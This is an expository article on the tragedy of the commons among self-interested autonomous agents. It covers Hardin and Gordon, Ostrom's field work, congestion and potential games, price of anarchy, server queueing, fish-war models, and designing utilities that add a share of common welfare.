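# The tragedy of the commons among self-interested autonomous agents, and the design of utility functions to counter it

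## Shared resources, self-interested agents and equilibrium

The tragedy of the commons is the overuse of a shared resource by agents who each act in their own interest. Each does what is best for itself, given what the others do, and they all end up worse off than if they had shown some restraint. Economists studied the problem in fisheries and pastures, and computer scientists and control engineers now encounter it among programs and machines. One family of responses is utility design, which means choosing what each agent tries to maximise so that self-interested choices add up to a good result for the whole system.

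An autonomous agent, in this literature, is anything that chooses its own actions, such as a herdsman, a robot or a program that bids for computing time. Its utility function assigns a number to every combination of choices that it and the other agents might make, and the agent tries to make that number as large as possible. The function need not describe a wish or a feeling, and for a program it may be a few lines of code.

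Agents share a resource when several of them can draw on it and what one takes leaves less for the rest. Users who send jobs to the same servers lengthen each other's queues. Transmitters on the same radio channel interfere with each other. Boats that fish the same stock leave fewer fish for each other. Unlike a radio channel, a fish stock can also lose its ability to recover, so one season of heavy fishing can reduce catches for years. In each case, an agent that takes more gets all of the benefit but bears only part of the harm.

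### From the pasture to the computer network

The biologist Hardin (1968) named the problem in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, where he pictured a pasture open to all. Each herdsman asks what one more animal would be worth to him. He keeps the proceeds, a gain of nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the effects of the extra grazing, so his share of the loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, and so does every other herdsman.

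Hardin gave no formula, but his argument can be written as one. Suppose an animal brings its owner a benefit of 1 and does damage D, spread evenly over n herdsmen. The animal is worth 1 − D/n to the owner and 1 − D to the group. With ten herdsmen and damage of 3, the owner gains 0.7 while the group loses 2. The owner gains and the group loses whenever D is between 1 and n, a range that widens with every herdsman who joins. Hardin's own figures, taken literally, put D at 1, where the group breaks even on the animal, so ruin requires damage that grows as the pasture fills.

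Hardin thought private property had dealt with the problem for resources that people can fence. Air and flowing water cannot be fenced, so he proposed protecting them with laws and taxes, an approach he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". His example was the parking meter, which lets people park for a long time but makes it expensive.

Hardin was not the first to make this argument. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990) point out that he himself credited a series of lectures by Lloyd in the 1830s, and that the modern theory is usually credited to two resource economists, Gordon and Scott, whom Hardin does not mention. Gordon (1954), in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource*, traced the depletion of fisheries to the sea's failure to yield economic rent, which here means the value of the catch beyond what boats and crews cost. The sole owner of a fishing ground would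 protect that surplus by limiting the number of boats, but nobody can do this on the open sea. As long as the average boat more than covers its costs, more fishers have a reason to join, and they keep joining until the surplus is gone.

The two accounts differ in substance as well as in date. Karpoff (2021) calls Hardin's essay conceptually flawed because it derives the problem from free will in a world of limited capacity. He contrasts it with the older literature on property rights, including Gordon's article. The criticism has some merit, since the sole owner of a small pasture also faces a limited resource but has every reason to stop before overgrazing it. The problem comes from the gap between the total harm an agent's choice causes and the share the agent itself bears, and a designer of utility functions can try to close that gap.

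People can avoid the tragedy too. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues spent decades collecting cases in which users of a common resource had governed it themselves. Eighteen of 25 farmer-run irrigation systems performed well, and 33 of 44 groups of inshore fishers had informal rules about who could fish where and how. The self-organised systems that lasted had rules on who could use the resource and how much each could take, and the users watched one another and punished rule-breakers.

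In Ostrom's laboratory experiments, eight participants each divided tokens between a safe investment and a common pool. At the self-interested equilibrium, they would have put a total of 64 tokens into the pool, although the group would have earned considerably more with 36. When participants could not talk, they put in even more than 64. Once the experimenters allowed conversation, overuse fell and joint earnings rose. The pessimistic theory therefore predicted behavior best when people were strangers who could not communicate or make agreements. Many collections of computer programs are in the same position unless someone builds in ways for them to do so.

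Turner (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons and Distributed AI Systems*, argued that a tragedy of the commons would arise when agents in a distributed AI system (now called a multi-agent system) use a shared resource close to its capacity. The remedies he discussed were all borrowed from human societies and included conventions, privatisation of the resource, and Hardin's mutual coercion. Engineers can also change the agents' utility functions, an option legislators don't have with people.

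### A game between two transmitters

Stating exactly what goes wrong, and by how much, requires game theory. A game consists of a set of agents, each with a list of possible actions and a utility function.

In a simple example, two radio transmitters each have a home channel. Each transmitter always uses its own channel and may also broadcast on the other's. A channel delivers 4 units of data to a transmitter that has it alone, but only 1 unit to each of two transmitters that share it, because of interference. The table gives the data delivered to transmitter 1 first, then to transmitter 2.

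| | Transmitter 2: own channel only | Transmitter 2: both channels |
|---|---|---|
| **Transmitter 1: own channel only** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **Transmitter 1: both channels** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

*Welfare* is the designer's measure of how good an outcome is for the system, usually the sum of the agents' original payoffs. If a stands for the combination of everyone's actions and uᵢ(a) for the payoff of agent i, then

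W(a) = u₁(a) + u₂(a) + … + uₙ(a).

Here welfare is 8 when both transmitters keep to their own channels, 6 when one of them spreads out, and 4 when both do.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of actions from which no single agent gains by changing its own. Formally, a* is an equilibrium if

uᵢ(a*) ≥ uᵢ(aᵢ, a*₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every action aᵢ open to it,

where a*₋ᵢ means that all the others stay as they were. The equilibrium is pure if no agent randomises. Whatever its neighbour does, a transmitter gets 1 unit more by using both channels (5 instead of 4, or 2 instead of 1). So the only equilibrium is the bottom right cell, where each transmitter receives half of what it would have had if both had held back. Neither can repair this alone: the one that retreats to its own channel drops from 2 to 1.

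Two ratios measure the damage. The *price of anarchy*, a notion due to Elias Koutsoupias and Christos Papadimitriou, compares the worst equilibrium with the best attainable outcome, and the *price of stability* does the same for the best equilibrium:

price of anarchy = (lowest W at any equilibrium) / (highest W at any combination of actions)

price of stability = (highest W at any equilibrium) / (highest W at any combination of actions).

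Both ratios are at most 1, and higher is better. (In work that measures cost instead of welfare, the ratios are the equilibrium cost divided by the lowest possible cost, so they are at least 1.) The transmitters have a single equilibrium, so both ratios equal 4/8, or one half.

The price of stability and the price of anarchy can also differ widely. Suppose that interference destroyed the signal completely, so that a shared channel delivered nothing to either transmitter. A transmitter would then gain nothing by spreading out or by retreating, so all four cells would be equilibria. The price of stability would be 1 because mutual restraint would be an equilibrium, and the price of anarchy would be 0 because mutual jamming would be one too. A designer who can steer agents towards a particular equilibrium may care mostly about the price of stability, but one who cannot needs to know the price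 of anarchy.

### Why the improvements must come to an end

Some games have no pure equilibrium. For example, when a transmitter looks for a quiet channel and a jammer tries to follow it, one of them can always do better by switching channels. John Nash proved that every game with finitely many agents and actions has an equilibrium if agents may randomise, but that is little help to a machine that must settle on one configuration.

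The transmitters of the table escape this trouble because their game is a *congestion game*, a type that the economist Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1973. Each agent picks a set of resources, and each resource pays all its users the same amount, which depends only on how many there are. If nᵣ is the number of agents on resource r and wᵣ(nᵣ) is what each of them gets there, then

uᵢ(a) = the sum of wᵣ(nᵣ) over the resources r that agent i has picked.

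In the example, w(1) = 4 and w(2) = 1 on both channels.

Rosenthal showed that one function keeps track of every agent's incentives at once. A game with such a function φ is a *potential game*, and the condition reads

uᵢ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) = φ(aᵢ′, a₋ᵢ) − φ(aᵢ, a₋ᵢ).

Whenever one agent switches from aᵢ to aᵢ′ and the rest stay put, the potential changes by exactly as much as that agent's own payoff. For a congestion game the potential is

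φ(a) = the sum, over all resources r, of wᵣ(1) + wᵣ(2) + … + wᵣ(nᵣ).

The potential is the sum of the payoffs that agents would record on arrival if they reached each resource one at a time. When an agent leaves resource r, the sum loses the last payoff recorded there, wᵣ(nᵣ), which is what the agent was earning. When an agent joins resource r, the sum gains wᵣ(nᵣ + 1), which is what the agent will earn there.

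It follows that a pure Nash equilibrium exists. Suppose the agents move one at a time, each only when the move increases its own utility. Every such move raises φ, so the agents never return to an earlier combination of actions. Since there are finitely many combinations, the moves must eventually stop. At that point no agent can increase its utility by moving alone, which is the definition of a pure Nash equilibrium.

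The proof does not guarantee a good equilibrium. In the transmitter game, the potential rises from 8 under mutual restraint to 9 when one transmitter spreads out and 10 when both do, while welfare falls from 8 to 6 to 4. The agents increase the potential until they reach the worst cell in the table. Much of utility design consists of choosing utilities whose potential rises when welfare does, or at least does not lead the agents too far from high welfare.

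The guarantee holds only if the agents take turns, and the number of turns can be very large. If two transmitters are crowding one of two equal channels and both jump to the empty one at the same moment, they will crowd each other again and may jump back and forth forever. Paccagnan (2018) notes in *Distributed control and game design* that agents may pass through every possible combination of choices before they settle, and that finding a pure equilibrium of a general congestion game is as hard as any problem in a broad class of searches for a local optimum. But if each of n agents picks just one of m resources and always makes its most profitable move, the agents settle after at most n²m moves. For ten agents and five resources, that is at most 500 moves, even though there are nearly ten million combinations.

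### Agents the designer programs, and agents with owners

How much a designer can change this depends on who writes the utility functions. Paccagnan contrasts a swarm of drones on a rescue mission with privately owned self-driving cars. A single team builds the drones and determines all their interests. Each car has to get its own passenger to a destination quickly, whatever that does to traffic.

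With the drones, game theory is an engineering tool rather than a description of anybody's selfishness. The designer assigns each machine a utility function, adds a rule by which the machines revise their choices, and lets them run to an equilibrium. Computing the best plan and sending out orders may be infeasible, even for a designer who controls every machine. For the resource-allocation problems that Paccagnan studied, finding the allocation with the highest welfare is NP-hard, which in practice means that known exact methods take far too long on large problems. A central planner would also have to collect information from every machine and send orders back in time. Agents that respond to local information can act without a coordinator and keep going when some part of the system fails. However, they may stop at an equilibrium below the optimum, and the designer wants to know how far below.

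Customers of a cloud service are in the same position as the cars. The operator can decide how to schedule their jobs, but each customer's program serves that customer, who will replace it if it sacrifices its own deadlines to help other customers. A better utility function therefore helps only if the customer has a reason to adopt it. To provide that reason, the operator has to change what the customer actually gets, for instance through charges, often without knowing how much each job is worth. Paccagnan gives the further example of ride-hailing, where drivers wait where they expect the most profit while the platform wants cars in every part of the city.

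Social dilemmas can arise even when designers have full control over the code. Hogg (1995), in *Social Dilemmas in Computational Ecosystems*, showed that this can happen in large systems of programs built for a single overall goal. The causes include conflicting incentives and limited information. An agent that sees only part of the system, and sees it late, may act against the common goal even if it has no other goal. The same concern now applies to agents built on language models, which share codebases, databases and computing power. Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues, in *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, argue that such agents can produce unsafe results as a group even if each individually behaves as its developers intended.

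## How self-interested choice wastes a shared resource

The two transmitters lost half of what they could have had, but that fraction depends on the numbers in the table. A game defined by a formula instead of a table shows how the loss depends on the number of agents.

### The harvesting game

Suppose that n agents draw on a resource of size 1, such as the capacity of a network link. Agent i takes an amount xᵢ between 0 and 1, and T is the total that all the agents take. The more they take, the slower the link becomes and the less each unit of it is worth. If a unit is worth 1 − T, agent i earns

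uᵢ = xᵢ(1 − T), where T = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ.

Two agents earn the most in total when they take half of the resource between them. If each takes a quarter, each earns ¼ × ½ = 0.125. If one of them takes x while the other stays at ¼, it earns x(¾ − x), which is highest at x = ⅜. This raises its own earnings to 0.141 and cuts the other agent's to 0.094. The other agent then does best to take 5/16, the first cuts back to 11/32, and both approach one third, where each earns 0.111, less than the 0.125 they earned at the start.

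For any number of agents, the equilibrium follows from what a small increase is worth to the agent that makes it. Agent i earns 1 − T on each extra unit, but the extra use also lowers the value of the xᵢ units it was already taking. Its net gain per extra unit is therefore 1 − T − xᵢ. At an equilibrium this gain must be zero, so xᵢ = 1 − T for every agent. That makes all the takes equal, and since T = nxᵢ,

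xᵢ = 1/(n + 1) and T = n/(n + 1).

Each agent then earns 1/(n + 1)², and all of them together earn n/(n + 1)². For the group as a whole, welfare is W = T(1 − T), which reaches its maximum of ¼ when T = ½. The equilibrium therefore yields a fraction

4n/(n + 1)²

of the best attainable welfare.

| Number of agents | Take of each agent | Total take | Welfare | Share of the best welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
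| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 89% |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.833 | 0.139 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.909 | 0.083 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.010 | 4% |

As the number of agents grows, the surplus disappears, as Gordon predicted for fishing on the open sea. This effect depends on the number of separate decision-makers, which may be far smaller than the number of machines. For example, a thousand drones that all maximise the same team's total payoff count as one agent.

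*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) analyses a version of this game in which the payoff is zero, rather than negative as in the formula above, whenever T exceeds 1. This version has extra equilibria in which every agent earns nothing. If two agents each take the whole resource, for example, neither can earn anything by changing only its own take. The price of anarchy is then 0. If overuse instead brings a loss, an agent in that position will cut back, and the equilibrium in the table is the only one. The price of anarchy and the price of stability then both equal 4n/(n + 1)².

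Apt and Schäfer note that infinitely many outcomes are optimal, because welfare depends only on total use. One of them gives a single agent half the resource and everyone else nothing.

### The cost that each agent leaves out

An extra unit is worth 1 − 2T to the group and 1 − T − xᵢ to the agent that takes it. The difference, T − xᵢ, is the amount the other agents are taking. Each extra unit lowers the value of every unit the other agents hold, and agent i has no reason to count that loss. Economists call such an uncounted effect on others an *externality*.

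With ten agents at an equal optimum, each takes 0.05. An agent that takes slightly more gains 0.45 per extra unit, while the other nine together lose 0.45. The group's total stays the same, but the agent gains, so it takes more. At the equilibrium, its own gain from taking more has fallen to zero, and the others together lose about 0.82 per extra unit. Each agent there bears one nth of the damage it does, as Hardin's herdsmen did, because it holds one nth of the units that lose value.

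An agent that restrains itself alone does little to reduce the total take. Suppose one of the ten cuts its take from 0.091 to 0.05. The other nine respond by increasing theirs, together replacing nine tenths of the cut, so the total falls only from 0.909 to 0.905. The restrained agent's earnings drop from 0.0083 to 0.0048, while each of the others now earns 0.0090.

The game has a potential, which explains where the agents end up:

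φ = T − T²/2 − (x₁² + x₂² + … + xₙ²)/2.

Welfare, by comparison, is T − T², which peaks at T = 0.5. With many small agents, the squared terms in φ nearly vanish, so φ keeps rising until T is close to 1, and agents that adjust one at a time end up there. If ten agents start at 0.05 each and all adjust at once, each jumps to 0.275, which overloads the resource. They all then drop to zero, and afterwards alternate between taking 0.5 each and taking nothing.

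The designer still has to decide whose payoffs count as welfare. Apt and Schäfer point out that nearly the same algebra describes Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much of the same product to make and the price falls as total output rises. The firms produce more than is best for them as a group, but their customers benefit from the lower price. A welfare function that also counted the customers could rank this higher output above the output that is best for the firms.

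### Roads and queues

In the harvesting game, the agents take too much in total. Self-interested agents can also waste a resource when their total use is fixed, by crowding into the wrong part of it. The economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic example in 1920. A thousand drivers must travel from one town to another. A wide road always takes 1 minute, while a narrow one takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it, and each trip takes 1 minute. If half the drivers used the wide road, their trips would still take 1 minute, but the others' would take only half a minute. Total driving time would fall from 1,000 minutes to 750.

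The price of anarchy in Pigou's example, measured by total delay, is 1000/750, or 4/3. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos later proved that the ratio is never higher in any road network where every delay rises linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the flow. Computer queues behave differently because delay rises sharply as a server approaches full capacity.

Kishor and Niyogi (2026), in *On the Tragedy of the Commons in Heterogeneous Distributed Resource Allocation*, study users who divide their jobs among servers of unequal speed. Server j can complete μⱼ jobs per unit of time on average and handles them in order of arrival. Jobs arrive at random, and λⱼ is the average rate at which all users together send them to server j. Under standard assumptions about the randomness, the mean time from a job's arrival to its completion is

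1/(μⱼ − λⱼ).

Each user has a fixed stream of jobs and chooses what fraction to send to each server, aiming to minimise the mean delay of its own jobs. The delay at a server depends only on that server's spare capacity.

If user i sends jobs to server j at rate yᵢⱼ, sending slightly more there costs it, per extra job,

1/(μⱼ − λⱼ) + yᵢⱼ/(μⱼ − λⱼ)².

The first term is the delay of the extra job, and the second is the delay it adds to the user's other jobs on the same server. At an equilibrium this sum is the same on every server the user uses. A planner minimising the mean delay of all jobs would use the same expression with λⱼ in place of yᵢⱼ, because the planner also counts the delay added to other users' jobs, which the user again ignores.

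On every server in use, the planner leaves spare capacity in proportion to the square root of the server's speed, so a server four times as fast gets twice as much. Selfish users leave too little spare capacity on the fast servers. Kishor and Niyogi prove that if the servers are ranked by speed, the combined load on the fastest one, the fastest two, and so on down the ranking is always at least as high at equilibrium as at the optimum. They also prove that users never employ a server the planner would leave idle, although they may leave idle one the planner would use. Because the first result concerns combined loads, some of the slower servers in use may still carry too little.

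An example with two servers shows the size of the effect. Suppose the fast server completes 4 jobs per unit of time, the slow server completes 1, and jobs arrive at a total rate of 3 from many small users. If all the jobs go to the fast server, the delay there is 1/(4 − 3) = 1. A job sent to the empty slow server would also take 1/1 = 1, so no user gains by switching, and this is the equilibrium.

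The planner divides the 5 − 3 = 2 units of spare capacity in proportion to the square roots of the servers' speeds, which are 2 and 1, so the fast server gets 4/3 of a unit and the slow one gets 2/3.

| | Jobs to fast server | Jobs to slow server | Delay on fast server | Delay on slow server | Mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 (if used) | 1 |
| Optimum | 2.67 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 0.83 |

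The equilibrium is thus 20% slower than it needs to be. At the equilibrium, moving one job to the slow server would not delay that job and would save the others 3 units of waiting in total. As more jobs moved, the ones on the slow server would start to be worse off for having moved. At the optimum, one job in nine takes twice as long as the rest, and its owner would rather send it back to the fast server.

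The loss is much smaller with a few large users, since each bears much of the delay it causes. If two equal users generate the whole load in this example, the mean delay at equilibrium is about 0.84, less than 1% above the optimum. With ten, it is about 0.91. Kishor and Niyogi give two examples, each with two users and two servers, one of which is about fourteen times as fast as the other. In one example, the users leave the slow server idle when it should have received a small share of the jobs. The loss is still below 0.5% in both.

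These mild cases are consistent with another of their theorems, which states that the price of anarchy has no upper bound. The proof of that theorem relies on a special family of systems, in which one server has speed 1 and the other m − 1 servers have speed 1/m² each. The load is only 1/(2m) below the total capacity, and it comes from a growing number of ever smaller users.

In an example with ten servers, one is a hundred times as fast as each of the others, and the load takes up about 95% of total capacity. In the limit of many small, self-interested users, the delay is 200 units of time on every server, while the optimal allocation has a mean delay of about 60. The users load the fast server to 99.5% of its capacity, whereas a planner would load it to 97.4%. This difference of about two percentage points more than triples the mean delay. With a hundred servers, built and loaded in the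 same way, the mean delay is about 29 times the optimum.

Losses on this scale occur only when a cluster has many independent users, very unequal servers and hardly any spare capacity. An operator who keeps a comfortable reserve avoids the worst losses. But spare capacity costs money, so a well-utilised cluster with many customers may be closer to losses of this size than the small examples suggest.

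### Resources that grow back

Nothing in these games carries over from one day to the next, but a fish stock does, so an agent that depletes it also loses part of its own future catch. Whether this loss is enough to restrain the agent depends partly on how much it values the future.

Levhari and Mirman (1980), in *The Great Fish War*, built the standard model, in which two parties fish the same population. In the form that Amir and Nannerup (2000), in *Information Structure and the Tragedy of the Commons in Resource Extraction*, give it, the stock is x at the start of a season and the parties catch c₁ and c₂. Next season's stock is

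(x − c₁ − c₂)^α, with α between 0 and 1.

An unfished stock settles at 1. Each party values a season's catch at the logarithm of its size, so an extra fish is worth more to a party that has caught few. For each season of delay, the party multiplies the value of a future catch by a discount factor δ between 0 and 1. A patient party has a δ close to 1.

If the two could act as one, they would leave a share δα of the fish in the water each season. Suppose instead that each decides on its own and looks only at the current stock. An extra fish now is worth 1/c to a party that catches c. Its cost in later seasons works out as δα/(1 − δα), divided by the number of fish left behind. Setting the two equal for both parties gives a catch for each of (1 − δα)/(2 − δα) of the stock, so that the share left in the water is only

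δα/(2 − δα).

For n parties, the same calculation gives δα/(n(1 − δα) + δα) as the share of the stock left each season. When α = ½, the long-run stock equals this share, which makes it easy to compare the effects of patience and the number of parties.

| Long-run stock (unfished stock = 1) | Joint optimum | Two rivals | Ten rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient (δ = 0.9) | 0.45 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Impatient (δ = 0.2) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

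Two patient rivals leave nearly three times as many fish in the sea as an impatient sole owner. A low stock therefore does not prove a tragedy of the commons, since it may be what the users want. Patience does not prevent overfishing. The rivals overfish compared with their joint optimum in both rows, and ten patient rivals leave fewer fish than the impatient sole owner. The stock never reaches zero in this model because the growth formula lets even a tiny population rebound quickly. A real population that cannot recover once it falls below a certain size might collapse under the same behavior.

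The parties overfish because neither can be sure of catching later what it spares now. If one leaves more fish, the other sees a larger stock next season and catches more. Amir and Nannerup show that when both parties must commit at the outset to a catch for every future season, regardless of the state of the stock, the equilibrium coincides with the joint optimum. Neither party can then react to a larger stock by catching more, so a party that spares a fish can catch it and its offspring later.

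Amir and Nannerup suggest that regulators could have fishers submit binding schedules of this kind. These schedules guarantee the optimum only if the fishers affect each other solely through the stock. The guarantee would no longer hold if they also sold their catch in the same market and drove down the price. The model also has no bad years, and fishers bound to rigid schedules could not respond to one.

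Cave (1987), in *Long-Term Competition in a Dynamic Game*, lets the parties in the fish war respond to each other's past actions, which can take the place of a binding commitment. They can agree on a moderate catch and threaten to return to ordinary rivalry permanently if either exceeds it. Whether this threat can sustain the joint optimum depends on the growth rate and the parties' patience. For α = ½, the one-time gain from cheating equals the lasting loss at a discount factor of about 0.55. The patient rivals in the table could therefore hold the stock at 0.45, but the impatient ones could not hold theirs at 0.10. The threat also works only if the parties can detect cheating. Two parties who know the growth rule can infer each other's catch from the stock, but this becomes harder with many parties or when the stock fluctuates by chance.

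Even agents that respond only to the present stock need not overfish. Dutta and Sundaram (1993), in *The Tragedy of the Commons?*, characterised all equilibria of this type in games like the fish war and found an example in which the agents underuse the resource. They also proved that the agents' payoffs always fall short of the optimum. Underuse is also wasteful, so a healthy stock does not show that the agents are using it efficiently.

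*Markov Perfect Nash Equilibria in a Class of Resource Games* (Sorger, 1998) shows that a standard model with a sufficiently productive resource has infinitely many such equilibria. All of them eventually lead to overexploitation, but some keep the stock close to its efficient level for an arbitrarily long time. With enough agents, harvesting at the maximum rate is also an equilibrium.

Akao and Sorger (2012), in *On the sustainability of a common property resource*, went further and proved that almost any smooth path of the stock, whether the stock ends up depleted or plentiful, is an equilibrium of some game that meets the usual assumptions of economics. However, they choose the game to fit the path, and the more sharply the path reacts to small changes in the stock, the more impatient the agents have to be. The theorem rules out a general proof that commons end in ruin, but gives little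 indication of which outcome is likely for a given fishery.

Akao and Sorger take up an older objection to Hardin's argument, made by the economist Partha Dasgupta. Herdsmen have to buy and look after their animals, and if that cost rises quickly with the size of the herd, they will stop adding animals before they ruin the pasture. If the private cost is negligible, the outcome depends largely on whether the group is closed. A fixed set of users can reach any of several equilibria, while an open resource ends up like Gordon's fishery.

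These conditions can change abruptly. In a model by Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger (2019), an unmanaged common can support more users, relative to the cost of harvesting, when its ecosystem is more productive. Past a critical point, the common is ruined. A crash in productivity, a surge in users or a fall in the cost of harvesting can push it past that point, even if the users are no greedier than before.

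## Adding a share of the common welfare to each agent's utility

The simplest way to make agents count the losses they impose on others is to include the common welfare in their utilities. The designer gives every agent the utility

rᵢ = uᵢ + αW,

where uᵢ is the agent's original payoff, W is welfare, and α is a weight of zero or more. Since W includes the agent's own payoff, the agent counts its own gains 1 + α times and everyone else's α times. At α = 1, a unit that another agent loses weighs half as much as a unit of its own. Game theorists call the new game an altruistic extension of the old one.

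If the original game has a potential φ, the new game has the potential φ + αW, because every agent's utility has gained the same term. A finite potential game therefore still has a pure equilibrium for any α. In the transmitter game, the original potential rises as the transmitters spread out, but at α = 1 the new potential falls from 16 when both show restraint to 15 when one spreads out and 14 when both do. Transmitters that adjust one at a time now move towards restraint.

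Adding a share of the common welfare W to each agent's utility has no effect on incentives when W is the same in every outcome, because it only adds a constant. For example, this happens when a jammer gains exactly what a transmitter loses.

### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer define the *selfishness level* of a game as the smallest α at which some welfare optimum becomes a pure equilibrium. To find it, start at an optimum and suppose that an agent could gain G by changing its action, while welfare would fall by L. The agent stays put if αL is at least G, so α must be at least G/L. The largest such ratio, over all agents and all tempting changes, is the weight that this optimum requires. The selfishness level is the lowest weight that any optimum requires. (If an agent can profit by moving from one optimum to another, L is zero and no weight will hold it at the first.)

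The transmitters face a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each of two agents does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. A transmitter that abandons mutual restraint gains 5 − 4 = 1 and welfare falls from 8 to 6, so the selfishness level is 1/2.

In a public goods game, each agent decides how much of its budget to put into a pot, which an organiser multiplies by m and divides equally among all n agents. Withholding one unit gains the agent 1 − m/n and costs the group m − 1, so for m between 1 and n the level is

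(1 − m/n)/(m − 1).

In the traveller's dilemma, two agents each claim a whole number from 2 to 100. If the claims match, both agents receive that amount. If they differ, the agent with the lower claim receives that claim plus a bonus b, and the other receives the lower claim minus b. Selfish agents undercut each other until both claim 2. When both claim 100, an agent that lowers its claim to 99 gains b − 1 but reduces the pair's total by 2, so the level is (b − 1)/2.

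| Game | Welfare at the selfish equilibrium, as a share of the best | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|
| Two transmitters | 50% | 0.5 |
| Public goods, ten agents, m = 2 | 50% | 0.8 |
| Traveller's dilemma, b = 2 | 2% | 0.5 |
| Harvesting game, two agents | 89% | infinite |

The two columns are largely unrelated. The selfishness level measures how tempting it is to leave the optimum, while the price of stability measures how much the agents lose once they settle on another outcome. Apt and Schäfer prove that any positive selfishness level can occur with any degree of inefficiency.

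Adding agents can raise or lower the level. With m = 2, the level of the public goods game rises from 0.5 for four agents to 0.98 for a hundred, because each contributor gets back a smaller share of its contribution. Apt and Schäfer also analyse a prisoner's dilemma for n agents, in which an agent can pay 1 to give every other agent 2. There the level falls from 1 for two agents to about 0.06 for ten, because the same payment benefits more agents.

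### Why the harvesting game never quite reaches its optimum

For the harvesting game, in which an agent that takes xᵢ earns xᵢ(1 − T) and T is the total take, Apt and Schäfer prove that no finite weight makes any optimum an equilibrium. Suppose the total is at its best value of ½ and an agent that holds a takes a little more, ε. Its own payoff rises by (½ − a)ε − ε², while welfare falls by only ε². The ratio of the two is

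(½ − a)/ε − 1,

which grows without limit as ε shrinks. With ten agents at 0.05 each, an extra 0.01 gives a ratio of 44 and an extra 0.001 gives 449. Welfare is flat at its peak, so the first small step away costs the group almost nothing, but the agent's own payoff is still climbing. An unequal split doesn't help, because at least one agent always holds less than half of the resource.

Apt and Schäfer's reading is that players will not select an optimum however much one involves them in the common welfare. That is true of the exact optimum, but the agents can come close. With the welfare term included, an agent's net gain from an extra unit is 1 − T − xᵢ + α(1 − 2T). Setting this to zero for every agent gives

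xᵢ = (1 + α)/(n + 1 + 2nα),

and the fraction of the best welfare that the agents still lose is

((n − 1)/(n + 1 + 2nα))².

| Weight α | Total take, ten agents | Share of best welfare, ten agents | Share of best welfare, 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.909 | 33% | 4% |
| 0.1 | 0.846 | 52% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0.714 | 82% | 76% |
| 1 | 0.645 | 92% | 89% |
| 5 | 0.541 | 99% | 99% |

At α = 1, the loss stays below one ninth for any number of agents. A game with an infinite selfishness level can therefore be easy to repair if the designer accepts 90% of the optimum.

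The selfishness level is also sensitive to details that hardly affect the outcome. If the ten agents can take only multiples of 0.01, the level drops from infinity to 44, and with multiples of 0.001 it is 449. In either case, the agents reach about 92% of the best welfare at α = 1. Apt and Schäfer suggest a fuller measure, a function that gives the price of stability at each α. The table above shows that function for the harvesting game at a few values of α.

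The agents' remaining self-interest is useful because it determines how much each one gets. For any finite α, the only equilibrium is for all agents to take the same amount. Agents that maximised only welfare would accept any division of the half.

With this design, an agent in the harvesting game needs little information, because it can work out its best take from α and the total that the others take. In general, though, an agent has to know how its action affects everyone's payoffs.

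### What the measure assumes about payoffs

Adding the same constant to every payoff, or multiplying every payoff by the same positive number, leaves the selfishness level unchanged. Other changes can alter it greatly even when selfish agents would behave exactly as before. Suppose a transmitter that spreads out alone receives 6 units of data instead of 5. The equilibrium is the same and still yields half of the best welfare, but a transmitter that leaves the optimum now gains 2 units and reduces the pair's total by only 1, so the level rises from 0.5 to 2. Doubling only the first transmitter's original payoffs also raises it to 2. The weight is therefore meaningful only if the designer measures all payoffs in a common unit.

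A sum of payoffs also ignores how they are divided among the agents. For this reason, *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) adds up the logarithms of the payoffs instead, which favours more equal outcomes.

### Bad equilibria that remain, and new ones

The selfishness level concerns only the best equilibrium, so worse ones may remain. At exactly α = ½, each transmitter is indifferent between its two actions, so all four cells of the table are equilibria. Above ½, mutual restraint is the only equilibrium. Other dilemmas are harder to resolve. Roesch, Leonardos and Du (2024), in *The Selfishness Level of Social Dilemmas*, show that joint defection can remain an equilibrium at the selfishness level, which leaves two agents in a *stag hunt*, where both would prefer to cooperate but neither wants to cooperate alone.

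The transmitters would be in this position if spreading out together gave them 3 units each instead of 2. The selfishness level would still be ½. But a transmitter that then retreated alone would drop from 3 units to 1 while total welfare stayed at 6, so no weight on the common welfare would make it worthwhile to retreat first. The traveller's dilemma has the same defect on a larger scale, because once α reaches the selfishness level, every pair of matching claims from 2 to 100 is an equilibrium.

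Apt and Schäfer considered requiring every equilibrium to be optimal, but found that this often gives an infinite value even for simple coordination games.

A welfare term can create a bad equilibrium. Suppose ten agents must each use one of two facilities, one costing 1 and the other 19, and the users of a facility split its cost equally. If selfish agents all start at the expensive facility, they pay 1.9 each, so one leaves to pay 1 alone, and the rest follow until everyone shares the cheap one. With α = 1, the first agent stays, because leaving would save it 0.9 but raise the total cost by 1, since the other nine would still have to pay for the expensive facility. All ten therefore stay there, at 19 times the lowest possible total cost.

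This example adapts one from *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011), which proves that the worst equilibrium in cost-sharing games of this kind can cost up to n(1 + α) times the optimum. For ten agents, this bound doubles from 10 to 20 as α goes from 0 to 1, while the paper's bound on the best equilibrium improves from 2.93 to 1.96.

This trade-off is milder in congestion games whose delays rise linearly with the number of users. As α grows from zero towards infinity, the worst-case ratio for the worst equilibrium rises from 2.5 to 3, while the ratio for the best equilibrium falls from about 1.58 to 1. *On Linear Congestion Games with Altruistic Social Context* (2013) also shows that when agents care only about others, even the best equilibrium can be arbitrarily bad.

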